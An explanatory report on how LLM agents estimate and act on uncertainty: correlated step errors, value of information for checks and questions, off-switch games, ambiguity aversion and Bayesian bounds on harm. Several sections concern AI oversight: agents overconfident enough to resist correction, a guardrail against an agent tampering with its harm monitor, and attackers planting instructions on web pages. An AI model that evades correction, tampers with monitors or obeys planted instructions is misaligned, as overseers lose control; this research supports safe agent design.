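A single task also takes an agent a series of steps. One simple way to estimate the chance that the whole task succeeds is to multiply the agent's stated probabilities of success for each step. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* proves that the result can be wrong even if the probabilities for every step are perfectly calibrated, meaning that they match the observed frequencies of success.

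An agent can be calibrated on every step of a task and still get the task's chance of success wrong by multiplying its estimates. Suppose a task requires two steps, and both succeed if a fair coin lands heads and fail if it lands tails. An agent that gives each step a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated, but multiplying gives 25% for the task, when the true figure is 50%. If instead the first step succeeds on heads and the second on tails, the agent is still calibrated on each step and the product is still 25%, but the task can never succeed.

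An unknown fact can link two outcomes the way a single coin flip can. Suppose an agent planning a migration doesn't know whether the newer or older database driver is installed. If both steps need the newer driver, they succeed or fail together, but if one needs the newer driver and the other needs the older one, exactly one will fail. Shared ignorance can therefore involve failures that rule each other out as well as failures that coincide.

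For two steps with success probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, the correct formula adds a term for their correlation *ρ*:

P(both succeed) = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))√(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The formula also applies to failures. For the two safeguards with the Beta(1, 99) distribution, *ρ* is only about 0.01, yet it doubles the chance that both fail. A test of a few hundred scripts would almost certainly not detect a correlation that small.

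In longer tasks, the probabilities multiply correctly only if each one assumes that all the earlier steps succeeded. The gap between this conditional probability, *q*ₖ, and the ordinary success probability of step *k*, *p*ₖ, is:

*q*ₖ − *p*ₖ = *ρ*ₖ√(*p*ₖ(1 − *p*ₖ))√((1 − *R*ₖ₋₁)/*R*ₖ₋₁)

*R*ₖ₋₁ is the chance that every earlier step succeeded, and *ρ*ₖ is the correlation between that event and success at step *k*. The last factor grows as error-free runs become rarer, so even a weak correlation can have a large effect late in a long task. Adding up the sizes of the gaps gives an upper limit on the error from multiplying the ordinary probabilities. This limit is not always useful, since in a representative 20-step case it exceeds 100% once the correlations reach about 0.13.

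### Experiments with agents

The researchers measured these correlations in ALFWorld, a simulated household where agents do chores. An agent built on Qwen3.5-9B, a small model with downloadable weights, made 512 attempts at 134 games, with at most 50 steps per attempt. The simulator's planner calculated the distance to the goal after each step, and the researchers counted a step as correct if it did not increase that distance.

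Multiplying the average success rates of the first 20 steps gave a 49% chance that all of them would be correct, but all 20 were actually correct 62% of the time. For 50 steps, the product was 14% and the actual figure was 27%. Mistakes were concentrated in some attempts, so more of the others had none, as would happen with the migration agent with an unknown failure rate.

The correlation between a step and the earlier record was 0.079 across all attempts, but only 0.035 among repeated attempts at the same game, so part of the correlation came from some games being harder than others. Stricter definitions of a correct step raised the correlation within games to 0.178 and 0.395. Llama-3.1-8B, another small model, also had clear correlations under the stricter definitions (0.267 and 0.265), but not under the lenient one. The results are good evidence that an agent's errors depend on each other,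 but weaker evidence that ignorance is the cause, because one bad step can also leave the agent in a worse position for the next.

A second experiment removed that possibility by giving a model chains of four unrelated questions on school mathematics or trivia. The researchers tested 150 chains in each of four conditions and found a small correlation (0.089) in only one, where the model answered mathematics questions within a single conversation. Multiplying the model's stated confidences still gave poor estimates. The average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 0.16–0.20 for single questions to 0.36–0.53 for whole chains. In the condition with a correlation, overconfidence about single questions inflated the estimate by about 47 percentage points, while dependence between answers changed it by about 5. For models this overconfident, correcting the individual estimates matters more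 than modelling the links between them.

Developers can avoid multiplication by asking the agent for the chance that the whole task will succeed. In a third experiment, an agent built on Qwen2.5-32B had up to six steps to answer each of 300 questions from HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several documents. Its estimates were 17 points too low at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model, answered more questions correctly (72% against 66%), but its estimates were too high at every step, by about 25 points early on and 61 points late. The late figure is based on only 13 estimates.

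In ALFWorld, the Qwen agent's estimates of its chance of success were 12 points too low in the first ten steps and 42 points too high in the last ten. The researchers compared the agents' estimates with a forecast based only on the step number, using AUROC, the probability that a successful attempt gets a higher estimate than a failed one. Guessing scores 0.5. The step number scored 0.755 for Qwen and 0.768 for Llama, while the agents' own estimates scored 0.533 and 0.293. Failed attempts tended to run until the step limit, so an attempt that was still running late was more likely to fail. Llama's estimates were worse than guessing because they were usually higher for failed attempts than for successful ones.

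Qwen made its first mistake about a third of the way through an attempt, and Llama about a fifth of the way through. Both agents stated about 85% confidence in the mistaken action. In roughly 60% of these attempts, the agent later returned to its earlier distance from the goal, as measured by the planner. But no more than about 10% of the attempts succeeded, because the repairs had used up too many steps.

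The models tested on the long household tasks were much weaker than the best agents of late 2026, so those agents' errors may differ in size. But the two-step counterexample applies to any agent, however capable, whose steps depend on the same unknown fact.

### Errors that pass between agents

When agents work together, one agent can treat another's mistake as evidence. In *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026) distinguish three patterns. The receiving agent may adopt the sender's error, correct it, or replace the sender's correct answer with a mistaken one of its own. Links between agents can therefore reduce errors as well as spread them.

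In an earlier method, PropUQ-MAS, the receiver inherits risk from the sender's possible error. Rejecting the message reduces this inherited risk, but a less reliable sender can never make the receiver look safer. Ganguly and colleagues instead train a model to estimate how each message changes the receiver's risk if the sender was right and if the sender was wrong. They weight these two effects using the estimated chance that the sender was wrong, add the result to the evidence about the receiver itself, and repeat the calculation for the next agent.

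They tested the method on teams of four agents built on small Qwen3 models. The teams used three layouts: each agent saw only the previous agent's answer, each agent saw all the earlier answers, or a final agent summarized answers that the others had produced separately. Across three sets of questions, the method raised the AUROC for errors in the final answer by about 0.05 on average, compared with an estimate that ignored incoming messages. In the one-after-another layout, tracking risk through several agents added about 0.03.

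The improvement was uneven. With the largest of the small models, PropUQ-MAS sometimes did better than the new method, scoring 0.783 against 0.723 in one test on mathematics questions. The new method also needs the receiver's answer to estimate the risk, so it can help people decide which results to recheck, but it cannot stop an agent from acting on a bad message.

Agents can also make the same mistake without exchanging messages. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* warns that agents with similar training may agree only because they have the same blind spots, so a second agent's approval can add little evidence. If two copies of the same model review a migration script and each has a 1 in 100 chance of missing a danger, the chance that both miss it may be much closer to 1 in 100 than to the 1 in 10,000 expected if their errors were independent. A simple program that refuses to run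 the script unless it finds a recent backup would also miss some dangers, but it would not repeat the model's errors about the migration tool.

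## When an agent should check, ask or refuse

A check is useful only if its result could change what the agent does next. Suppose an agent wants to free disk space by deleting a directory that looks abandoned. Deleting it is worth 1 if harmless and −50 if harmful, and the agent estimates a 5% chance of harm. Deleting without checking is worth 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.55 on average. Refusing is worth 0, so an agent that can only delete or refuse should refuse.

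If the 5% comes from ignorance, the agent may do better by checking first. Perhaps the danger is that some program still uses the files, and the agent could find out by reading the access log, which would take time worth 0.1. In 95% of cases it would find that nothing uses the directory and delete it, and in the rest it would leave the files alone. Checking first is therefore worth 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 − 0.1 = 0.85.

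If the 5% comes from randomness, the same check doesn't help. Perhaps nobody needs the directory, but the disk is faulty and one deletion in twenty corrupts other files. Reading the log would leave the risk at 5%, so the agent should refuse without reading it.

The value of information is the amount by which learning something first improves the expected result of a decision. For a check or question *q*, it is:

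VoI(*q*) = Σ_y P(*y*) max_a E[*U*(*a*) | *y*] − max_a E[*U*(*a*)]

*y* is a possible answer, *a* is an action and *U* is the value of the result. The first term is the average value if the agent chooses its best action after each answer, and the second is the value of its best action now. In the directory example these are 0.95 and 0, and subtracting the penalty of 0.1 for checking leaves 0.85. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu et al., 2026) turns this into a rule for agents that talk to users. The agent asks the question with the highest value after subtracting the penalty for asking it, and acts once no question is worth asking.

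The value of information cannot be negative if getting it takes no time or resources, because the agent can always ignore the answer. The statistician I. J. Good proved this in 1967. According to *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025), the proof assumes that the agent maximizes expected results and is certain that it will update its beliefs correctly, and that learning does not change its options or goals. Neth doubts that real AI agents will meet these conditions, partly because exact updating can take an impractical amount of computation.

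### Cheap, costly and unreliable checks

Few checks are perfect. Suppose the access log is sometimes out of date, and that checking it is equally reliable whether or not a directory is in use.

| How often the check is right | Chance of harm after a reassuring result | Value of the information | Value after a cost of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| 90% | 0.6% | 0.61 | 0.51 |
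| 80% | 1.3% | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| 70% | 2.2% | 0 | −0.10 |

Deleting is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is below 1 in 51, or about 2%. A reassuring result from the check that is right 70% of the time lowers the risk from 5% to 2.2%. That is still above the threshold, so the agent should refuse, and the check was worth nothing even though it reduced the agent's ignorance. A check that carries a penalty of 0.1 has to be right about 75% of the time to be worth running.

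Whether the agent should ask also depends on how much would be lost by waiting for an answer. If the only person who knows about the directory is asleep, and waiting until morning would mean a loss of 2, the agent should refuse, even though that person could remove all its doubt.

If a perfect check reduces the payoff by 0.1, the agent should delete without checking when the chance of harm is below 0.2%, refuse without checking when it is above 90%, and check first in between. An agent that is 99% sure the directory is unused should therefore still read the log, because checking first is worth 0.89 on average and deleting at once is worth 0.49. A rule such as "ask if less than 95% sure" would not trigger this check, because it doesn't account for how much the agent stands to lose.

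### Agents that calculate the value of a question

Dong and colleagues tested the effect of stakes with two guessing games. In one, an agent had to identify an animal from a list of 100, and a correct answer was worth 1. In the other, it had to pick one of 15 diseases using real conversations between doctors and patients, and a correct answer was worth 10. Each question carried a penalty of 0.05 in both games. In the disease game, an agent that used the value of information to decide whether to ask another question kept asking for several rounds after an agent with a fixed confidence threshold had stopped.

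Across these games, a flight-booking task and a shopping task, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. It did worse when the penalty for asking questions was high. In the guessing games with Gemini 2.5 Flash, it scored 5.01 against 3.65 for the best alternative at a penalty of 0.05, but 1.38 against 2.28 at a penalty of 0.10. At 0.20 it scored −0.96, while an agent that asked nothing scored 0. An agent that correctly estimated the value of its questions would, on average, do at least as well as one that never asked, so this agent must have overestimated that value.

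The calculation is only as reliable as the probabilities that go into it. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested three common uncertainty scores on simulated customer-service tasks with GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5. The scores' AUROC for telling successful attempts from failures ranged from 0.47 to 0.69, where guessing gives 0.5.

Some methods choose the question that most reduces uncertainty, whether or not the answer matters to the task. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach with its own system, REVOIR. In REVOIR, a language model writes and weights several guesses about what the user wants. The system then simulates the user's answer under each guess and estimates how much the answer would improve the agent's next action. On ambiguous questions, the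 approach based on reducing uncertainty gave answers of similar quality to REVOIR's but asked the user more questions.

REVOIR was also tested in a simulated kitchen, where the agent cooked for users with unstated preferences such as non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users' preferences, it satisfied 56–59% of its current users' preferences, against 44% for an agent trained to ask clarifying questions, while asking about a fifth as many questions. The users were simulated, and real people may answer less helpfully.

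REVOIR also asked less when users could easily correct a wrong answer afterward. Ordinary reasoning models rarely asked for clarification at higher effort settings, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that the extra reasoning went into composing an answer. Relying on corrections makes sense when an agent answers a question about a film, but not when it permanently deletes something.

### Matching the response to the doubt

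| Source of the doubt | Suitable response | When the response fails |
|---|---|---|
| The request has several possible meanings | Ask the user | The user doesn't know either, or every meaning calls for the same action |
| The agent has not seen a settled fact | Look it up | The lookup costs more than it could save |
| A query gives unreliable results | Repeat it | The same error comes back every time |
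| The risk is known and too high | Refuse, or limit the damage | Refusing would do more harm than acting |

If a user writes "clear out the old project", only the user knows whether that means archiving it or deleting it. The agent should ask before it deletes anything, because the answer is no use once the files are gone. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) treats a mid-task question as a special case of the value of information, and notes that existing theories predict that the question's value depends on when the agent asks it.

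An answer can be useful without telling the agent anything about the files. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) points out that a question has no positive information value if the answer would not change the agent's beliefs, its authorization or the value of its later actions. Authorization matters because a user who knows nothing about the directory may still be the only person entitled to approve deleting it.

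Repeating a query helps only if its errors vary at random. Suppose the agent runs the 80% check twice, losing 0.1 each time, and deletes the directory only if both results are reassuring. If the errors are independent, this is worth 0.31, compared with 0.16 for a single check. If the errors come from an outdated index, the agent will get the same result both times, and the value falls to 0.06. The agent would do better to check a different source the second time.

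When the danger is random, the agent can still make the action safer. If copying the whole disk first reduced the possible loss from 50 to 2, deleting would be worth 0.95 − 0.05 × 2 = 0.85, before subtracting anything for the copying itself. Copying helps equally with the faulty disk and the unread log, because it doesn't depend on learning anything. The National Academies report on nuclear war and terrorism gives similar advice about warning systems. Officials who find a decision difficult because of ignorance may want more intelligence first, if they have the time and money, but the main remedy for random false alarms is a more reliable detector or an independent one.

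The same report warns that better information can increase uncertainty. An agent about to delete some files might estimate a 1% chance of harm, then find that somebody edited one of them that morning and raise its estimate to 40%. It is now much less sure what would happen, but it has avoided a deletion that it would otherwise have carried out.

### When to defer to a person

Asking for approval is also a way of gathering information. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this with a simple model in which a robot can act, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person to approve it or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it has incomplete information about what that is.

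If the person approves good actions and stops bad ones, waiting is never worse than the robot's best alternative. It is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The gain from waiting is:

Δ = min{ E[*U* | *U* > 0] P(*U* > 0), E[−*U* | *U* < 0] P(*U* < 0) }

For the directory, the two quantities in the brackets are 0.95 and 2.5, so the gain is 0.95. Asking a user who knows whether anyone needs the files gives the same gain as checking a perfect log.

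Neth retells an example by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an assistant considers booking an expensive hotel. The assistant thinks the booking's value to its user is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks first, the user approves with probability 0.6, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18.

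The result depends on the user's answer being related to the value of the action. If a person approves proposals at random with probability *p*, waiting is worth *p* times the value of acting, which can't be better than both acting and refusing. A user who approves half of all deletions without looking makes the directory proposal worth −0.775, and one who approves everything makes it worth −1.55, the same as having no approval step. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where the car should not offer the child an off switch.

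Often the person and the agent each know something that the other does not. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, illustrate this with code for deleting files. The user knows which version of the operating system is running, and the agent knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and these are the values of running the code:

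| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks without revealing which code it has, the user does best by approving only on version 2.0, and the average result is 1. The agent can raise the average to 1.75 by asking only about the newer code and running the older code without asking, since the older code can lose at most 1. If the agent could tell the user which code it has, the user would approve only code that matches the version, and the average would rise to 2. An approval request should therefore include everything the agent knows that is relevant to the decision.

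Garber and colleagues also prove that if the agent has all the user's relevant information, there is a best strategy in which the agent never waits for approval. If the user has all the agent's relevant information, there is a best strategy in which the agent never acts without approval. Both results assume that the agent and the user want the same thing and that asking does not itself lower the payoff.

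An agent may wrongly believe that it already knows everything the user knows. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an agent will be hard to correct if it is overconfident about the value of its actions, and ineffective if it is underconfident. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also notes that an agent with too much uncertainty defers so often that it is too inefficient to be useful.

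Neth adds that the agent might misunderstand the answer. In a version of the hotel example where the value lies between −10 and 90, booking at once is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5. If the assistant mistakes "yes" for "no", or the reverse, more than about 1.2% of the time, it does better on average by not asking. These weaknesses are a good reason for developers to require approval for irreversible commands, even when the agent calculates that going ahead is better.

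### Separate scores for the action and the request

Many agents report a single confidence score, which does not show whether they doubt their next step or the user's request. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) tested whether two scores would help. At every step, the agent rated its doubt about the request from 0 (fully specified) to 1 (critical details missing). It then chose an action and rated its confidence that the action would bring the task closer to completion. It was instructed to ask for clarification if its doubt about the request reached 0.5.

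Matsnev ran this method on five models, using an online shop and the ALFWorld household simulation. He made half of the tasks vague by removing details such as a product's colour or where an object should go, as in "put a mug somewhere". Agents that asked for clarification on a vague task received the full instructions. He compared the method with two others that each used a single confidence score, and one of these methods also kept earlier scores in the agent's memory.

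He scored the agents' requests for clarification with F1, which combines the share of tasks the agent asked about that were vague and the share of vague tasks it asked about. A perfect score is 1. The table compares the two-score method with the single-score method that kept earlier scores.

| Model | Shop, one score | Shop, two scores | Household, one score | Household, two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
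| GPT-5.1 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2-exp | 0.18 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.17 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.72 |
| Average | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

On the household tasks, the average with two scores was 36% higher than with a single score that agents remembered and 73% higher than with a single score they did not remember. Two scores beat both alternatives for every model on the shop tasks and for every model except DeepSeek on the household tasks.

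These are large improvements over weak competitors. When half the tasks are vague, an agent that asked for clarification every time would have an F1 of about 0.67. The two-score method clearly beat that in only three of its ten results. In the shop, its decision about whether to ask was correct in only about 49% of tasks on average, no better than chance.

The models also used the scale differently. On the household tasks, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 improved DeepSeek's F1 from 0.72 to 0.88 but reduced GPT-5.1's from 0.64 to 0.07. A developer would have to set the threshold separately for each model. Even then, a fixed threshold does not account for how serious a mistake would be.

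Asking better questions did not help the agents complete more tasks. Averaged over the five models and five sets of tasks, including three without added vagueness, the success rate was 28.6% with a single score that was not remembered, 27.8% when it was remembered, and 27.0% with two scores. Matsnev attributes the decline to the extra instructions leaving the model less reasoning for the task. With at most about 2,500 attempts per method, these small differences could be due to chance, but some individual drops were much larger. DeepSeek's success rate on the vague household tests fell from 56% with the remembered score to 23% with two scores. GLM-4.7, however, improved on both vague sets.

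All three methods left GPT-5.1 overconfident about its success on every set of tasks. Matsnev also acknowledges that he created the vagueness by deleting words. Real users are vague in less obvious ways, and the experiment did not measure whether the agents' questions were good.

Matsnev's two scores do not separate randomness from ignorance. Doubt about the request is ignorance that the user can usually remove, but low confidence in an action might come from an unread file, a bad network or a hard task. The experiment therefore supports separating doubts by what the agent can do about them, rather than by whether they come from randomness or ignorance.

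### Do the two labels do any work?

One might object that the value of information is enough to make the decision, and that the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are unnecessary. The formula needs only the probabilities, the possible answers and the value of each result. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* takes roughly this position. It measures uncertainty by the loss an agent expects from its best available action, then calculates how much new data would reduce that loss. For the directory, reading a perfect log reduces the expected loss by 0.95, which is the same as the value of information.

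The labels can also mislead. Suppose a log would reveal whether the chance of harm is 3% or 7%, and the agent thinks the two are equally likely. Its doubt about the rate is epistemic, but the log is worthless because the agent should refuse at either rate. If the possible rates were 1% and 9%, the doubt would still be epistemic and the average would still be 5%, but the log would be worth about 0.25 because the agent could go ahead at 1%. Veneziano's work on buildings also supports the objection, since the best design depended on what people might learn in time. Similarly, a chatbot can decide whether a follow-up question is worth asking without first classifying its uncertainty.

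But the agent can't work out from the 5% figure alone what a check could reveal. It also needs to know how much of the risk depends on facts the check would uncover and how much would remain afterward. This is the distinction between ignorance and randomness, applied to one particular check. *Optimal sequential decision making with probabilistic digital twins* (2021) accepts that these labels depend on the modeller's situation, but still models epistemic uncertainty separately because this is a natural way to study the effect of gathering information.

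The labels are also a useful shortcut, though "random" is more informative than "ignorance". If the agent correctly classifies a risk as random relative to every check it could make, it can skip the calculation and choose between refusing, accepting the risk and limiting the damage. If it classifies the risk as ignorance, it still has to find a check that is easy enough to be worth making and reliable enough to change its decision.

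The two labelling mistakes also lead to unequal losses. An agent that mistakes the faulty disk for an unread log loses 0.1 on a useless check, while one that makes the opposite mistake loses 0.85 by refusing a deletion it could have made safely. If the agent isn't sure which situation it is in, but can tell an irrelevant result from a reassuring one, reading the log is worthwhile when there is more than about an 11% chance that it would show whether the deletion is safe.

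## Extra caution when the odds are unknown

An agent can't always check before it acts. If it has no permission to list the backups and nobody answers its question, it must decide whether to run the migration without knowing if a backup exists. The average risk is still 1%, as with the bad network, but many people would be more reluctant to take the risk when it depends on the unknown backup. Economists call this preference for known odds ambiguity aversion. If only the average risk should guide a decision, the preference is a mistake, but some economists defend it as sensible caution.

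### Ellsberg's urn

The standard example comes from a thought experiment that the economist Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, describe a version with 120 balls in an urn. Forty are black, and the other 80 are red or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball, and a person has to make two choices between bets that pay $10:

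- a bet on black, or a bet on red
- a bet on "black or yellow", or a bet on "red or yellow"

Ellsberg expected people to choose black in the first case and "red or yellow" in the second. Those are the bets with known chances of winning, one third and two thirds.

No single set of probabilities fits both choices. A person who prefers black to red must think that P(black) > P(red). A person who prefers "red or yellow" to "black or yellow" must think that P(red) + P(yellow) > P(black) + P(yellow). Subtracting P(yellow) from both sides leaves P(red) > P(black), which contradicts the first choice.

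Experiments have generally confirmed Ellsberg's prediction, and Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), who survey the research, call ambiguity aversion ubiquitous in the real world. The pattern is less reliable when people stand to lose money, and in some studies most people facing a loss preferred the unknown odds. Human habits are therefore a poor guide to how an agent should treat a possible loss.

### Two rules that permit these choices

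Gilboa and Marinacci (2011), in *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, survey decision rules for people whose beliefs no single set of probabilities can express. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed the best-known one in 1989. A person lists every set of probabilities they consider plausible, works out the expected result of an action under each, and judges the action by the lowest:

*V*(*f*) = min_{*P* ∈ *C*} E_*P*[*v*(*f*)]

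Here *f* is the action, *v* is the value of its result and *C* is the collection of plausible probabilities. For the urn, *C* contains every mix from 0 to 80 red balls. A bet on red is worth nothing under its worst mix, which has no red balls, while a bet on black is worth $3.33 under every mix.

In 2005, Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed a less drastic rule, known as the smooth rule. It keeps a weight *μ* for each possible set of probabilities, but passes each expected result through a curve *φ* before averaging:

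*V*(*f*) = Σ_*P* *μ*(*P*) *φ*(E_*P*[*v*(*f*)])

If *φ* is a straight line, only the overall average matters. If *φ* flattens as results improve, a bad possibility lowers the total more than a good one of the same size raises it. The inner average is taken over randomness and the outer one over ignorance, as in the two loops of a nested simulation. The curve penalises only ignorance.

Suppose a person thinks the 80 unknown balls are either all red or all yellow, with equal weight, and uses the square root as the curve. Converted back into dollars, the bets are worth:

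| Bet | Average | Smooth rule | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | $3.33 | $3.33 | $3.33 |
| Red | $3.33 | $1.67 | $0 |
| Black or yellow | $6.67 | $6.22 | $3.33 |
| Red or yellow | $6.67 | $6.67 | $6.67 |

Both rules lead to the choices Ellsberg expected, and both distinguish between the three versions of the migration. As before, success is worth $3,000 and failure costs $100,000. The smooth rule now needs a curve that allows for losses, such as −e^(−*x*/50,000), where *x* is the expected result in dollars at a given failure rate.

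| Version | Average | Smooth rule | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | $1,970 | $1,970 | $1,970 |
| Driver | $1,970 | $1,945 | −$2,665 |
| Backup | $1,970 | −$311 | −$100,000 |

Refusing has a value of zero, so an agent using the smooth rule would run the migration with the unknown driver but not with the unchecked backup. An agent using the worst-case rule would run neither. The worst-case rule would also give the backup version the same value if the agent were 99.99% sure that a backup existed, as long as it still considered a missing backup plausible.

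### Plans that people abandon and news they refuse

Al-Najjar and Weinstein think ambiguity aversion is a mistake. They use Gilboa and Schmeidler's own test of rationality, under which a choice is rational if the person would not regret it after somebody explained its consequences. Ellsberg's choices look reasonable when a person makes them once, but Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that such choices lead to embarrassing behaviour when people can learn something between decisions.

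The urn example shows the difficulty. Suppose a person follows the worst-case rule, holds the "red or yellow" ticket, and then hears that the ball is not yellow. The chance that it is black is now between one third (if the urn has no yellow balls) and 100% (if it has no red ones), so the chance that it is red is between zero and two thirds. Under the worst-case rule, a ticket for black is worth $3.33, and the person's own ticket, which can now win only on red, is worth nothing. The person would therefore pay $1 to swap, abandoning the original plan.

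If the ball is yellow, there is no swap and the ticket pays $10. Overall, the person gets $9 if the ball is black, loses $1 if it is red, and gets $10 if it is yellow. Choosing "black or yellow" at the start would have left the person $1 better off with a black or red ball and just as well off with a yellow one.

A person who foresees this may prefer not to hear the announcement. Without it, they can keep the "red or yellow" ticket, which they value at $6.67, but they know that hearing it will lead them to swap for "black or yellow", which they value in advance at $3.33 even if the swap is free. They would therefore pay up to $3.33 to avoid a truthful announcement that costs nothing to hear. An agent built on the same rule might decline to read a log, which an agent that maximises expected results would never do if reading it were free.

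Sticking to the original plan avoids both problems but creates another. Suppose a person can pay a fee before the draw to add a $10 prize if the ball is yellow. If the ball turns out not to be yellow, they choose whether to bet on black or red. Someone who paid planned to bet on red, because the yellow prize and a bet on red together make a bet on "red or yellow". Someone who didn't pay planned to bet on black. Once the ball is known not to be yellow, the fee can't be recovered and the yellow prize can't be won, so both people face the same choice. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that an unrecoverable cost should not affect that choice.

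Defenders reply that refusing the news is a sensible precaution for people who can predict their own later choices, like keeping no cigarettes in the house. They also propose a different rule for learning, under which people drop whichever probabilities would make them abandon their plan. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that beliefs should depend on facts, not plans.

Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider suggested restricting which collections of plausible probabilities are allowed, so that the conflict cannot arise. For the urn, this means adding probabilities of black as low as one ninth, even though everyone knows it is one third. The person would then no longer prefer "red or yellow", so the theory would no longer explain one of the choices it was meant to explain.

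The objections don't prove that a single average is trustworthy. A person who invents a probability and sticks to it will never abandon a plan or refuse free information, but the probability may still be badly wrong. If an agent's 1% is little more than a guess, using it consistently doesn't offer much protection against that error.

The published version of Al-Najjar and Weinstein's critique, *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (2009), also explains why people make Ellsberg's choices. In ordinary life, whoever offers a bet on unknown odds may have rigged them, so it makes sense to be suspicious. People stay suspicious out of habit in experiments where nobody can rig anything. An AI agent does sometimes face an opponent, such as an attacker who plants instructions on a web page for it to read. Suspicion is then justified, but the agent can act on it by raising its estimate of the probability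 of harm and still use the average.

These objections are strong against the worst-case rule as a general theory of rational choice, but weaker against its use as a safety limit on irreversible actions. A developer who uses it that way can require the agent to make every free check before it calculates the worst case.

### A bound on the probability of harm

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, provide a mathematical basis for a worst-case limit of this sort. They imagine a committee of wise people who each have a theory about the world that fits the evidence equally well. One theory is correct, but nobody knows which. If the members vote on whether an action is dangerous, the one who is right may be outvoted. If the committee instead adopts the highest probability of harm that any member gives, the true probability cannot exceed it.

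Real theories are not equally plausible, so each needs a weight. Bayes' rule multiplies a theory's initial weight by the probability it gave to the evidence *D*, and then rescales the results so that they add up to one. The new weights are called the posterior. Suppose three theories about an action remain:

| Theory | Weight | Probability of harm | Weight × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.2% | 0.18% |
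| B | 9% | 10% | 0.90% |
| C | 1% | 50% | 0.50% |

The average risk is the sum of the last column, about 1.6%, and the highest risk is 50%. Bengio and colleagues define the cautious theory as the one with the largest product of weight and harm. Here that is theory B, so the cautious estimate is 10%.

The first result covers independent observations, such as repeated draws from one unchanging source. If the true theory has some initial weight, then after enough observations it will have more weight than any other. From then on, the cautious theory gives at least as high a probability of harm as the true one, because its weight times its probability of harm is at least as large and its weight is no larger.

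It is hard to know when there have been enough observations, and the result does not specify a number. If theory C were true in the example, the cautious estimate of 10% would be far below the real risk of 50%, because the evidence has not yet made the true theory the most probable one.

An agent's observations are rarely independent, because what it does now affects what it sees next. So the true theory may never get the most weight. Bengio and colleagues instead use the weaker fact that the chance of the true theory's weight ever falling below a fraction *δ* of its initial value is at most *δ*. For example, there is at most a 5% chance that it ever falls below a twentieth of its initial value.

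The second result turns this into a bound in three steps:

1. Rank the theories from most to least plausible.
2. Keep each theory whose weight is at least a fraction *α* of the combined weight of itself and all the theories above it.
3. Take the highest probability of harm that any of the remaining theories gives.

If *α* is smaller than *δ* times the true theory's initial weight, then with probability at least 1 − *δ* this figure never falls below the true risk. In the example, an *α* of 0.5 keeps only theory A and gives a figure of 0.2%. An *α* of 0.05 keeps A and B and gives 10%, and an *α* of 0.005 keeps all three and gives 50%.

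The guarantee requires a very small *α*. If the true theory started with a weight of 1% and a developer will accept a 5% chance that the bound ever fails, *α* must be below 0.05%. The agent then has to take some theories seriously that have a weight of about one in two thousand. The developer also has to guess the true theory's initial weight without knowing which theory is true.

The second result has an advantage when the evidence cannot distinguish between two theories. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and the other predicts when a monitoring system records harm. While the monitor works, both theories fit the evidence equally well, so their relative weights do not change. With a small enough *α*, both probably stay in the set. If the first theory counts tampering with the monitor as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper, before there is any evidence of tampering.

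### The exploding game

Bengio and colleagues tested the bounds in a simulated game with ten actions. Each action has ten features that are either on or off, and a hidden list determines which features are worth a point. An action's reward is its total points plus random noise. If any reward exceeds a threshold, the game explodes and ends, so the actions with the most points are also the most dangerous. The agent starts with equal weight on all 1,024 possible lists, learns from each reward, and plays for up to 25 rounds.

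A guardrail, a program that checks each action before the agent takes it, blocked any action whose estimated chance of an explosion exceeded a limit. The researchers compared several ways to estimate that chance, running 10,000 games for each setting.

| Source of the estimate | Result |
|---|---|
| The true list, which a real agent would not know | Almost no explosions under strict limits, many under a limit of 10% |
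| The average over all lists | No explosions under strict limits, frequent ones under looser limits |
| The highest risk in the plausible set, *α* near 0 | Almost every action blocked, with few explosions and low rewards |
| The highest risk in the plausible set, *α* near 1 | Few actions blocked and frequent explosions |
| The cautious theory | About as restrictive as the plausible set with *α* near 0 |

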